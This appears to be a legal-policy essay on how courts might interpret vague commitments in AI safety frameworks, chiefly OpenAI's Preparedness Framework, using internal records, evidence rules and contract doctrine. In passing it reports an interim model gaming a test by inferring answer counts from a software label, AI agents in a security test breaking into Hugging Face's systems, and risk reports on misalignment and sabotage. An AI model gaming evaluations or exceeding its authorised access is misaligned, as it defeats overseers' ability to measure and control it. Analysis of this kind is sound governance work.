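# Internal records and past practice as evidence of what vague AI safety commitments mean

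## Vague wording in AI safety policies and how it reaches a court

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer states which capabilities of its models call for which safeguards. Developers write these policies themselves, publish them, and revise them when they see fit. METR, a research group that tests AI models, proposed the idea in 2023, and the first such policy went into trial use that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published a framework, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

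Much of the wording in AI safety policies is vague. A company may promise to "sufficiently minimize" a risk without saying how small the remaining risk must be. If someone later accuses the company of breaking that promise, the published wording will not settle the dispute, and attention turns to how the company applied it, as shown in test reports on earlier models, minutes of the group that reviewed them, and emails in which executives made their decisions. Lawyers call such records extrinsic evidence because they come from outside the text. How much they can prove depends on what kind of vagueness the wording has.

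### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, first published its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023 and a second version on April 15, 2025. The 2025 version covers only what OpenAI calls severe harm, which means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks three areas where it thinks a model could contribute to harm on that scale: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement (models speeding up AI research, including work on their own capabilities).

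Each area has two capability thresholds. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing danger, while a model at the Critical threshold creates a new path to severe harm "with no ready precedent". In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". It is Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack given only a general goal. OpenAI commits not to deploy a High model until safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm. For a Critical model, it also requires such safeguards during development, even if it has no plans to release the model.

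Before deployment, OpenAI runs automated tests on a model and compiles the results into a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group of company leaders, uses the report to judge whether the model has reached a threshold (a threshold determination) or asks for deeper testing. A Safeguards Report describes the planned protections and the risk that would remain, and the SAG judges whether the protections are enough. The SAG only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision, appoints the SAG's members and may decide without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. The staffing of this process is also disputed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*,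 OpenAI denies this and says the team remains.

OpenAI plans to revise the framework. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it was about to release. Around the same time, it was dealing with an incident in which AI agents in a security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On August 18, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it "will evolve" the framework. The Next Web put it more strongly in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Yet OpenAI still used the version 2 test on September 1, when it designated Astra as its first Critical model in *Path to Astra* (2026). It released the model two days later, according to its *Safety overview*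 (2026). At the end of September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI was still "working on a framework" to codify its new training practices.

OpenAI wrote in version 2 of its framework that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but the update was apparently still pending when one did. A court might have to decide whether "we expect" amounts to a commitment at all.

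OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is easy to confuse with the Preparedness Framework. It is a compliance framework, a separate text that a developer publishes to satisfy a statute. It serves as OpenAI's official framework under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and as a public summary for the European Union's code of practice on general-purpose AI. Its upper cybersecurity tiers closely track the Preparedness Framework's thresholds, but its definition of harm starts much lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. Its central requirement is that risk stay within "acceptable levels". On the day it was published, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. Even so, anyone who wants to enforce the Preparedness Framework under the California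 statute will have to address OpenAI's nomination of the newer document.

### Vague, ambiguous and discretionary wording

A vague term has one meaning but unclear limits. For example, "sufficiently minimize" means reducing the risk far enough, but nobody outside the company knows how far that is. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI advertised version 2 as having "stronger requirements" for what the phrase means in practice. But a critique from the same month, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, argued that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards give no level of assurance.

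The critic seems right about the public text. OpenAI gives pages of example safeguards and ways to test them, but it warns readers not to treat the examples as a definitive checklist and attaches no passing score to any of them. However, the same framework has the company choose, for each safeguard in a deployment, a way to measure its effectiveness and "an efficacy threshold". If OpenAI follows its own procedure, it has set specific thresholds for each launch that don't appear in the published policy.

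An ambiguous term or sentence can be read in two or more distinct ways. If a model reaches the Critical cyber threshold, OpenAI is to "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". Suppose OpenAI has written the standards but built none of the protections. On one reading, the halt is over because "specified" means set out on paper. On the other, it continues because written standards alone don't protect anyone.

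The rest of the framework pulls both ways. "Specified" is an odd word to choose if OpenAI meant "installed". Elsewhere, however, OpenAI requires Critical systems to have sufficient safeguards during development, which makes it strange for development to resume with nothing in place. "Further development" is open as well: it could mean work on that one model or on anything equally capable. And OpenAI put the whole instruction in a column headed "guidelines", which gives a defense lawyer something more to work with. (The dispute over an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, grew out of another entry in the same table.)

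Discretionary wording leaves the decision to the company's judgment. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a threshold determination reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", so a model's strong test results don't bind anyone to a particular conclusion. If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model at all, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) makes the final determination. OpenAI may also adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, but only if it publicly acknowledges the change, keeps its own protections stronger than the competitor's, and judges that overall risk does not meaningfully rise. An outsider can check whether OpenAI made the public acknowledgment much more easily than they can check its judgment about overall risk.

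These categories overlap, and parties will often dispute which one a phrase belongs to. OpenAI writes that High models "must have safeguards that sufficiently minimize" the risk, which sounds like a standard a judge could apply. But it also makes the SAG responsible for assessing whether the safeguards do so. A plaintiff will argue that the company promised a result, and the company will answer that it promised a process in which its own experts judge the evidence.

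The classification matters because past conduct is evidence of something different in each case. With a vague term, it can show where the company drew the line. For example, OpenAI declared that the safeguards on its model Astra "sufficiently minimize" the risk for release and published some results. In tests with prompts designed to get around its refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests, against 59% for GPT‑5.6 Sol, an earlier model that OpenAI had rated High. The 91.5% rate does not establish a passing mark, because OpenAI also relied on monitoring and on restricted access to the model's most advanced cyber capabilities.

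A launch that went ahead shows that the company thought those safeguards were enough, but not how much weaker they could have been and still been acceptable. Showing that requires a record of the SAG rejecting a set of protections as inadequate, with its reasons. OpenAI has disclosed that it delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the protections, but not what the SAG thought of the earlier ones. If anyone wrote that down, it would be in the internal file.

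When a sentence is ambiguous, a company's conduct can show which reading it followed. In August, OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that fell short of its stricter security controls and let other work continue. It also held back its largest planned training run and restarted it on August 28, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. OpenAI seems to have followed the stricter reading of the halt instruction, applying it to each piece of work separately and putting protections in place before continuing development.

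OpenAI did not designate Astra as Critical until September 1, so it could reasonably reply that the August pause was a precaution and not an application of the halt instruction. If so, the pause is not evidence of what the instruction means. That reply is weakened by OpenAI's statement in its compliance framework that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. Either way, someone would need to establish which rule the staff thought they were following, and a blog post is poor evidence of that.

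When a policy's wording gives the company discretion, its conduct can show only whether it used that discretion consistently. The SAG "retains discretion" over when to request deeper testing of a model that may be near the Critical level. If it ordered such testing for five models, then skipped it for a sixth with the same scores a week before a planned launch, the record would make the sixth decision look bad, and the company would have to explain it. But the earlier requests, however many there were, would not make the testing mandatory.

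### How specific the frameworks are

OpenAI's policy is fairly typical in this respect. The most systematic comparison comes from SaferAI, a group that rates AI companies' risk management. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 51%, so a good part of the shortfall can't be explained by how new the field is.

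The scores on risk tolerance are the most relevant to vagueness. A risk tolerance is the maximum risk a company will accept, ideally stated as a probability and a severity of harm. All twelve companies scored below 25%, often because they defined their limits with words like "severe" or "acceptable" and gave no measurable conditions. Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies used discretionary phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and often did not make clear who had the final say. The researchers concluded that outsiders would struggle to predict what a company will do or to tell afterward whether it had kept its commitments.

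A framework loses points for omitting a practice as well as for describing it loosely, so a score of 18% does not mean that 82% of the text is vague. The researchers graded only the documents, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. They also noted that loose wording may be a pragmatic response to technical uncertainty. This is a fair point, because a company that commits to a number before it understands the risk may choose a bad one.

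### Routes to a court or regulator

This wording can come before a court or regulator in four main ways. In a contract claim, or a claim based on a similar promise, a customer or business partner argues that the policy was part of a deal or that they reasonably relied on it. In a negligence claim, an injured person argues that the company failed to take reasonable care, and uses the framework to show what precautions the company itself thought necessary. In a deception claim, a consumer protection agency or buyers argue that the published policy misrepresented what the company did. Finally, a statute may require a developer to follow its own framework. California's law is the leading example, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues point out that the law remains unclear on what counts as a violation.

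In a US lawsuit, the parties then enter discovery, the stage in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. A plaintiff who has read only the published framework can use discovery to obtain the Capabilities Reports, SAG recommendations and emails that show how the company applied it.

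## The records companies make when they apply their safety policies

A plaintiff who wants to know how OpenAI applied the phrase "sufficiently minimize" can ask for the records of its Safety Advisory Group (SAG). In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to document the reports that staff make to SAG, along with "SAG's decision and reasoning". If the company has no such records for a launch, it has broken its own documentation policy, whatever the disputed phrase means.

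OpenAI promises to record the SAG's reasoning but doesn't specify a format, a level of detail or how long it will keep the documents, so a record could be four pages or one line. The framework doesn't require a similar internal record of the chief executive's reasons for the final decision. OpenAI does promise to publish its reasoning for major deployments, but the framework lets it summarize or redact what it discloses.

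### The paper trail for one model

OpenAI released Astra, its first Critical model in cybersecurity, about four weeks after the first warning. The public has seen only the announcements and the system card (a summary of the model's tests and safeguards, published with the model). OpenAI's framework shows which other records should exist.

The records start before anyone tests the model, when the SAG approves a threat model for each area of risk, describing how the capability could lead to severe harm. Staff also set "indicative thresholds", test scores chosen in advance to suggest that a model has reached a capability level. These may be the best evidence of what a phrase like "reasonably hardened targets" means, because staff had to turn the words into something they could measure, ideally before a launch depended on the result. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the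 company drew on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts to choose preliminary thresholds for three new biology tests. Notes from those discussions could show what staff thought each threshold meant and where they disagreed.

Test results are precise but easy to misread. Astra scored 63% on a multiple-choice test of practical laboratory knowledge, below the indicative threshold of 80%. OpenAI still treated the model as above the threshold because it counts refusals as correct answers, which raises the score to 90%. A lawyer who found only the raw score might conclude that OpenAI regards 63% as dangerous. Test transcripts can matter as much as the scores. OpenAI retired a protein-binding test partly because transcripts showed that some interim versions of the model had inferred the number of right answers from a label in the test software.

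The Capabilities Report, which includes any observations that affect how to interpret the results, shows what evidence the SAG had when it made its decision. The report is carefully considered, so its explanation of why a score does or doesn't indicate High capability deserves weight. But the people who write it know that the SAG will review it, and they may soften doubts they expressed freely to each other.

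A reasoned decision from the SAG is probably the strongest record of how the company understood its own wording, since the group's job is to apply that wording. But the minutes may not show how much the members disagreed. The SAG's chair makes any final decision the group needs, so a line such as "SAG determined that the model is not High" could be written whether all the members agreed or half of them objected.

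The SAG's file should also show who made the decision and when, which OpenAI's announcements do not make entirely clear. On August 7, OpenAI wrote that it had concluded "last night" that it could not rule out Critical capability, but its August 18 post dated the determination to August 7. The difference may be trivial, but it affects when OpenAI had to start monitoring all use of Astra with tools, a new requirement triggered by the determination. OpenAI did not name the SAG in the August 18 post or in the September 1 post that designated the model as Critical, so "we" could mean the SAG, the chief executive or both.

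The Safeguards Report is more useful than the Capabilities Report for interpreting a phrase like "sufficiently minimize". It is supposed to identify the ways severe harm could happen, match each one to specific protections, and describe how well those protections work. Its assessment of the remaining risk comes closest to showing how much risk the company was prepared to accept. But the report is slanted, because its purpose is to argue that the protections are enough, so an earlier draft or a request from the SAG for more testing may reveal more about how much risk the company would accept.

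The final decision may leave the shortest record. The framework makes OpenAI's leadership responsible for "accepting any residual risks". Suppose the chief executive approves a launch with an email that reads, "I accept the residual risk." That could mean the risk was small enough to satisfy the policy, or that it wasn't and the company went ahead anyway. The email proves little unless the SAG's recommendation is attached. The board's safety committee can also demand reports from leadership, and its papers would show how executives explained the standard to it. But those papers are further from the test data, and executives have reasons to make their reports reassuring.

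OpenAI also lets any employee report a possible violation of the framework and promises to track and investigate these reports. A complaint shows how one employee read the policy. The company's response is better evidence of how the company reads it, because an investigator must decide what the policy required before deciding whether a violation occurred. But an investigator who closes a complaint for lack of proof may never decide what the policy required.

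Employees also discuss these decisions in emails and chat messages. They write them quickly, often before they know how a decision will turn out, so the messages are good evidence of what someone knew at the time. But a message may also be a joke, a guess or a complaint from someone who lost an argument.

The system card is the easiest record to get, but it omits the most. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that the SAG and OpenAI's leadership had reviewed earlier models and found them below High in cybersecurity. GPT-5.2-Codex, for example, lacked the required "operational consistency." On a test OpenAI uses to measure consistency, that model scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. A plaintiff would want the SAG's own reasons, to find out whether those three points or something else explained the different decision about GPT-5.3-Codex.

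Companies also revise system cards after publishing them. On September 22, almost three weeks after release, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health tests because it had misconfigured the original tests. Anyone using a card as evidence of what the company believed at launch needs the version from launch day.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that its two internal reports parallel those in the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's safety framework. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, in which it argues at length about how much danger its models pose. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) presented an early one, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as "practice" for obligations that the policy might later impose. In court, Anthropic could use that label to argue that a practice report sets no standard for a required one, while a plaintiff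 could argue that it shows what the company expected a required report to involve.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is more useful for this purpose than a set of minutes because it breaks the argument about misalignment (a model acting on goals its developers did not intend) into numbered claims with stated likelihoods. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment that it has failed to detect. If they do, it considers it only "somewhat likely" that its protections would mitigate the catastrophic harm. Readers can see which claims support the overall rating and ask how the rating would change if one were false.

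A series of risk reports can also show where a company draws the line between two vague ratings. Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in its August report, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Whatever changed between the two reports is evidence of what separates the ratings. But a rating can stay the same while the support for it weakens. The same post noted that Anthropic kept the risk from automated research at "low" with less confidence, because its models had outgrown its best tests. Anthropic had also changed two of its capability thresholds since the previous report, so a lawyer needs to check which version of the policy a finding is based on.

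Outside reviewers sometimes see more than the public does. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the August report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review but made no redactions.

Even a company's complete internal records may not settle whether a model reached a threshold. The research group METR saw a private version of Anthropic's risk report and extensive other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at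 Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), disclosed that Anthropic had removed from the published text most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence was open to several plausible interpretations. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which would help a lawyer decide what to request in discovery.

Anthropic has also published notes on its own noncompliance. When it revised the Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024, it disclosed that it had completed one set of evaluations three days late. It also identified tests in which standard techniques might have drawn slightly better performance from the model. Anthropic counted these as lapses even though it judged that they posed minimal risk, which is good evidence that it read the testing interval as a deadline and not as a rough target. A company that had published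 such a note would have trouble later defending a two-month delay as within the spirit of the policy.

More recent disclosures concern larger problems. The same blog post on the August report described an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous use, which the company had not noticed earlier. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, listed several other lapses, including unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. An engineering failure is not automatically a breach of the policy, so these admissions help show what the policy means only where Anthropic identified the requirement it had failed to meet. A company also chooses which lapses to publish, and admitting to a three-day delay does it little harm.

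Google DeepMind publishes model cards, its version of system cards. For some of its strongest models, it also publishes separate reports on whether they have reached a "critical capability level", its name for a threshold. Both are useful for finding out what Google DeepMind decided, but like OpenAI's system cards, they are finished public documents. Drafts and records of internal arguments would have to come from the company's files.

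### Getting the records admitted at trial

A document can be revealing and still never reach a jury. In US federal courts, the usual obstacle is hearsay, a statement made outside the courtroom that a party offers to prove that what it asserts is true. Courts generally exclude hearsay, but the Federal Rules of Evidence let in most of the records described here. (Privilege, which can protect communications with lawyers, is a separate obstacle.)

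In federal court, Rule 801(d)(2) allows a party to use an opponent's statements against it. When the opponent is a company, this includes statements its employees made while they worked there about matters within the scope of their jobs, even if they didn't have permission to speak for the company. A plaintiff suing OpenAI could use the rule for the Capabilities Report, the SAG's minutes, the system card and most emails about work. State courts have different evidence rules, and California's are stricter about which employees' statements count as the company's.

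OpenAI could not use Rule 801(d)(2) to introduce its own minutes in its defense, because the rule covers only statements offered against the party that made them. It would probably rely on Rule 803(6), the exception for business records. The company would have to show that someone with knowledge made the record, or supplied the information for it, at or near the time of the event. It would also have to show that it made such records as a regular practice and kept this one in the course of its regular activities.

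A SAG file that OpenAI creates for every launch fits this exception well, and the promise to document the SAG's reasoning helps show a regular practice. An engineer's one-off email usually doesn't fit. A judge can also exclude a business record if the other side shows that its source or preparation makes it untrustworthy. Minutes that someone wrote after the lawsuit began would be clearly open to that challenge.

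Reviews by outsiders are harder to use against the company. METR's staff are not Anthropic's employees, so their conclusions count as Anthropic's statements only if Anthropic authorized METR to speak for it or adopted the conclusions as true. Anthropic published METR's review of the pilot report alongside the report, but a company can publish criticism without agreeing with it. The internal review that Anthropic published at the same time is easier to use, because employees wrote it as part of their work.

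Some uses of a record avoid the hearsay problem altogether. If the SAG sends the chief executive a memo advising against a launch, the memo is itself the advice, so a plaintiff can offer it to show that the chief executive received a warning, without relying on the truth of anything in it.

Rule 406 can fill gaps in the file by allowing evidence of an organization's routine practice to prove that it acted the same way on a particular occasion. Suppose the Capabilities Report for one model is missing, but staff testify that they always count refusals as correct answers before sending scores to the SAG. A court could infer that they did so for that model too. The rule suits mechanical steps like this much better than judgments about whether safeguards are sufficient, which depend on the facts of each launch. It also proves only what the company did. Whether a habit shows what a commitment means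 is a separate legal question about past practice.

### When an engineer's email contradicts the minutes

Suppose OpenAI's staff decide before a launch that a filter for cyberattack requests must catch 98% of them in testing. It catches 94%. On March 10, an engineer writes to a colleague, "94 isn't sufficient. We agreed on 98 and we're shipping anyway." The Safety Advisory Group's minutes for March 12 read, "Safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk. Recommend deployment." After an attack in June, a victim sues and argues that "sufficiently minimize" required the filter to catch 98%.

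A court would want to know what the engineer's job was. If the engineer ran the filter tests, the email concerns a matter within the scope of that job, so it is admissible under Rule 801(d)(2). It is also good evidence that the 98% figure existed. If the engineer worked on billing software and only heard about the tests from a colleague, the email is probably inadmissible, and it would deserve little weight even if admitted.

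The SAG decides whether safeguards are sufficient, and even the engineer who ran the tests had no authority to do so. The email is therefore weak evidence of the company's official view. A better argument for the plaintiff is that the framework calls for an efficacy threshold for each safeguard, the email indicates that staff set one at 98%, and the minutes record no reason for accepting 94%.

OpenAI could answer that 98% was the target for one filter and that the SAG considered the filter together with monitoring and limits on access. Assessing safeguards together is sensible, and the answer would be convincing if the Safeguards Report gave the same explanation, but it would look like an excuse if it first appeared in a lawyer's letter in August.

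When each document was written affects its value as evidence. The engineer wrote the email two days before the meeting, so the SAG could have seen it. If someone forwarded it to the members, the plaintiff can ask why the minutes don't mention it. An email written on March 20 could not have influenced the decision, although it might still be right about the 98%. If the engineer had left OpenAI by then, Rule 801(d)(2) would not cover the email as an employee's statement, and the plaintiff would probably need the engineer to testify. The minutes would lose much of their value if the file history showed that someone rewrote them after the June attack.

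In this case, the minutes are better evidence of what the SAG concluded, and the email is better evidence that staff had set a higher target. Neither shows whether missing the target was supposed to stop the launch, though the document in which staff first set the 98% figure might.

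## Whether a company's private intentions count as evidence of meaning

Under US contract law, the meaning of a company's words depends on what they reasonably conveyed to the people who read them. An intention the company kept to itself normally doesn't count, even if an old memo records it exactly. A plaintiff can therefore get an internal email admitted at trial and still find that it proves nothing about what a safety framework means.

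### The objective theory of meaning

Under what lawyers call the objective theory, a contract has "nothing to do with the personal, or individual, intent of the parties". This classic statement of the theory comes from a 1911 banking case, *Hotchkiss v. National City Bank*, and California's chief justice, Traynor (1968), quoted it in *Pacific Gas & E. Co. v. G. W. Thomas Drayage etc. Co.* The theory protects the person who receives a promise, who can read its words but can't know what the writer privately intended.

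A California appeals court applied the rule in *Gault v. Sass Elec., Inc.* (2016), a dispute over the payment terms of a settlement. The only conflicting evidence came from declarations (written statements for the court) in which the people involved described what they had understood and intended. The court held that "undisclosed subjective intent" was irrelevant to the meaning of the wording, and it interpreted the settlement without the declarations.

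Those declarations were also easy to distrust because they came after the dispute had started. A memo from before the dispute is more believable, but if nobody outside the company saw it, it has the same legal defect, because it could not have affected how anyone else understood the words.

The theory can bind people to more than they intended. In *Epic Communications, Inc. v. Richwave Technology, Inc*, Rushing (2015) recalled an earlier case about a release (an agreement to give up legal claims) that covered "all persons". The court held that those words protected even someone who wasn't a party to the agreement, unless there was evidence to the contrary. A developer that promised safeguards for "all models" would have similar trouble arguing that it had privately meant only the models it sells.

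### When a court looks beyond the text

A judge must be willing to look outside the text before weighing an internal record as evidence of meaning. California and New York, whose laws often govern technology contracts, take different approaches to this question.

In the California case, a contractor agreed to replace the metal cover of a utility's steam turbine and to "indemnify" the utility (cover its losses) for injury to property. The cover fell and damaged the turbine's rotor, and the utility sued for $25,144.51 in repairs. The contractor argued that the clause covered only damage to other people's property. It offered as proof admissions by the utility's own agents and evidence of its own conduct under similar contracts with the utility. The trial judge remarked that the clause used classic wording for claims by third parties, but ruled that its plain language also covered the rotor.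 He therefore refused to hear the contractor's evidence.

Traynor reversed the decision. He argued that a judge who reads only the text still relies on something outside it, the judge's own experience of language. Under his test, extrinsic evidence is admissible if it helps prove "a meaning to which the language of the instrument is reasonably susceptible". A California judge therefore considers the evidence provisionally to see whether the words could have the proposed meaning. If they could, the judge admits the evidence to help decide what they do mean. Earlier California courts had used extrinsic evidence to find that a "ton" in one lease was 2,240 pounds and that "United Kingdom" in a film contract included Ireland.

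The test has limits. In *Dore v Arnold Worldwide Inc* (2006), a letter allowed an employer to end a man's employment "at any time". He argued that the company had implicitly agreed to fire him only for good cause. The California Supreme Court held that the phrase, on its own, could not reasonably have that meaning.

In New York, courts should generally enforce clear, complete written agreements as written. Kaye (1990) applied this rule in *W.W.W. Associates, Inc. v. Giancontieri*, a dispute over a land sale that either side could cancel. The buyer wanted to use outside evidence to show that the cancellation clause existed only for the buyer's benefit, so that it could waive the clause and force the sale. Kaye refused to consider that evidence. The same court repeated the rule in *South Road Associates v. IBM* (New York Courts, 2005), a lease dispute in which it used the lease's other provisions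 to determine what "premises" covered.

A recent New York case is more difficult for anyone suing over a safety framework. New York Appellate Digest (2025) described a plaintiff with two lawsuits who settled one using a form with a space for listing claims to exclude. The plaintiff's lawyer left the space blank. The trial judge thought this was an oversight, but the appellate majority enforced the form, reasoning that leaving something out of a document never makes it ambiguous.

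Safety frameworks leave out a great deal, but a New York court would be unlikely to use an internal target of 98% to fill a gap merely because the published policy gives no number. The plaintiff would have to show that the figure bears on the meaning of a word in the policy, such as "sufficiently".

New York courts might consider a company's internal records when interpreting "sufficiently minimize". They treat wording as unambiguous only if there is no reasonable basis for a difference of opinion about it, and this phrase probably fails that test. The choice of state matters more for words that look clear at first. OpenAI's instruction to halt development until it has "specified" certain safeguards is an example. A New York judge could decide that "specified" plainly means "written down" without considering other evidence, whereas a California judge would first look at any emails in which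 staff assumed that the safeguards had to be working.

Another restriction, the parol evidence rule, bars evidence of earlier promises or negotiations, spoken or written, that would contradict a written contract the parties meant to be final, or add to one they meant to be complete. Open Casebook's *Interpretation* calls the rule "fierce" because the judge has to keep the evidence from the jury rather than tell the jury to give it less weight. The rule does not bar evidence that explains the contract's existing words. As Traynor pointed out, a court has to know what the terms mean before it can tell whether anything contradicts them.

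If a framework formed part of such a contract, a planning document written before publication could help explain "sufficiently minimize", but it could not add a separate promise to publish every test score. The rule does not cover records of later launches because they came after the contract, though they must still be relevant.

The rule can also hurt a plaintiff at an earlier stage. If a customer's contract has an entire-agreement clause and doesn't mention the safety framework, the company will argue that the framework was never part of the contract.

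### Using private records without relying on private intent

A plaintiff who accepts that private intentions are irrelevant might still use the company's internal records to show that the words can support the plaintiff's reading, that the company knew people would read them that way, or that the company once read them that way itself.

Showing that a reading is possible is the easiest of these and proves the least. If several OpenAI employees, long before anyone sued, used "halt further development" to mean stopping work on every model of the same capability, that is some evidence that competent readers can take the phrase that way. It would help in California, where the judge has to decide what the wording could reasonably mean. But a judge can often see the possible readings without such evidence, and a possible reading may still be wrong. Engineers also develop private jargon. A code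 word known to one team at OpenAI would be weak evidence of what the public understood, unlike a "ton" of 2,240 pounds, which was a recognized measure outside the company that used it.

Evidence that the company knew how others understood its words is stronger. The main authority is section 201 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of US contract law by the judges, lawyers and academics of the American Law Institute. Courts often follow it but don't have to. Under section 201, if both sides gave a term the same meaning, that meaning governs, even if it is unusual.

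If two parties gave a contract term different meanings, Section 201 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts adopts the first party's meaning if, when they made the agreement, the first party did not know the second meant something different and the second knew what the first meant. It also adopts the first party's meaning if the first had no reason to know of the difference and the second had reason to know what the first meant. If neither test is met for either party, neither is bound by the other's meaning, and they may have no agreement on the point.

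Suppose a bank signs a contract in June in which OpenAI promises to follow its Preparedness Framework. The bank takes the framework's instruction to "halt further development" to cover all equally capable models. In April, an OpenAI policy manager had written to a colleague, "Customers will think this means we stop everything at this level. We only mean the one model." OpenAI neither changed the wording nor told the bank.

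The second sentence of that email states an undisclosed intention, which is irrelevant under the objective theory. The first sentence shows that OpenAI knew how customers would read the phrase. If the bank did not know that OpenAI meant something narrower, section 201 favors the bank's reading.

This claim could fail in several ways. If the manager had written the email in September, it would not show what OpenAI knew in June. An email predicting how journalists would read the phrase would help only if the bank read it the same way. A bank that never opened the framework attached no meaning to the phrase. The bank would need evidence from before the contract of how it had understood the phrase, such as a note by its risk department, since testimony prepared for the lawsuit would be easy to doubt. A member of the public with no contract has a harder problem, because section 201 settles disputes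 between the parties to an agreement.

California has a similar rule. Under section 1649 of its Civil Code, courts interpret an uncertain promise the way the person making it believed the other side understood it. Taken literally, the test is what the company believed its readers understood. In insurance cases, however, California courts have applied the section by asking what a policyholder could reasonably expect, which is closer to the objective theory.

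The plaintiff's remaining option is to show that the company once accepted the reading it now denies. For example, OpenAI's head of security might have written in an email, "Under the framework, we have to stop all of it," and the company might now argue in court that no sensible reader could take the framework that way. The email would be useful because its author knew the published words well and was interpreting them, not reporting a secret plan.

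A strict judge could still exclude it as evidence of meaning, because the rule quoted in *Gault* that private understandings are irrelevant makes no exception for harmful ones. The plaintiff could reply that Traynor included admissions by the utility's agents among the evidence the trial judge should have considered. But Traynor did not describe what the agents had said or whether they had said it to the contractor. His decision is therefore good authority for considering a company's admissions, but less so if the company never communicated them.

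Even if the judge admits the email, it does not bind the company to that reading. The head of security may have misread the policy, or may have been repeating someone else's cautious recommendation.

### Why harmful emails count for more than helpful ones

Suppose a second OpenAI executive wrote on the same day, "The framework only stops work on this one model." The two emails are equally private, but a court will probably treat them differently.

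The plaintiff can use an internal record that supports its reading as an admission by OpenAI. If OpenAI offers a record that supports its own reading, the plaintiff will call it self-serving, and the rules of evidence make it harder for a company to introduce its own out-of-court statements. The objective theory is also an obstacle, because OpenAI would be asking the court to adopt a reading it never shared with its customers. Section 201 does not help OpenAI, because its private reading is not evidence that the bank knew of it.

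This imbalance is sensible up to a point. People rarely write things that hurt their own side unless they believe them, while a helpful note may be an attempt to build a record. But if nobody expected a dispute when the executives wrote these emails, the executives had little reason to distort the truth, and the helpful email is about as credible as the harmful one.

The helpful email still has uses. If the plaintiff argues that OpenAI invented the narrow reading for the lawsuit, an email from before the dispute is a good answer. If OpenAI had sent the email to the bank before the two signed the contract, it would no longer be private and would be strong evidence for the company. If forty employees took the narrow view and one took the broad view, the single harmful email would look like a mistake.

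An internal email saying "We wrote 'sufficiently' so nobody can hold us to a number" would mostly support the company as evidence of meaning, because it suggests that the wording doesn't commit the company to a number, though it would look bad to a jury. The email could do more damage in a deception claim, where what the company knew can matter in itself.

### Musk v. OpenAI

*Musk v. OpenAI*, formally *Musk v. Altman*, came close to testing much of this in court. Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and gave it about $38 million. He sued in 2024, arguing that he gave the money on the condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and keep its technology open source.

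No single document set out that promise, so Musk's lawyers tried to establish it from messages. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) described texts from 2015 in which Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, asked Musk for $30 million over five years. Musk replied that they needed to discuss governance because he didn't want to fund something that went in "the wrong direction". Weeks later, Altman wrote that he planned a "pure play" nonprofit. The objective theory didn't rule out these messages, since the two men had sent them to each other, but it was unclear whether they amounted to a promise with definite terms.

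In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued. According to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, she found the emails "highly suggestive" but insufficient by themselves, and called the existence of a charitable trust a "toss-up".

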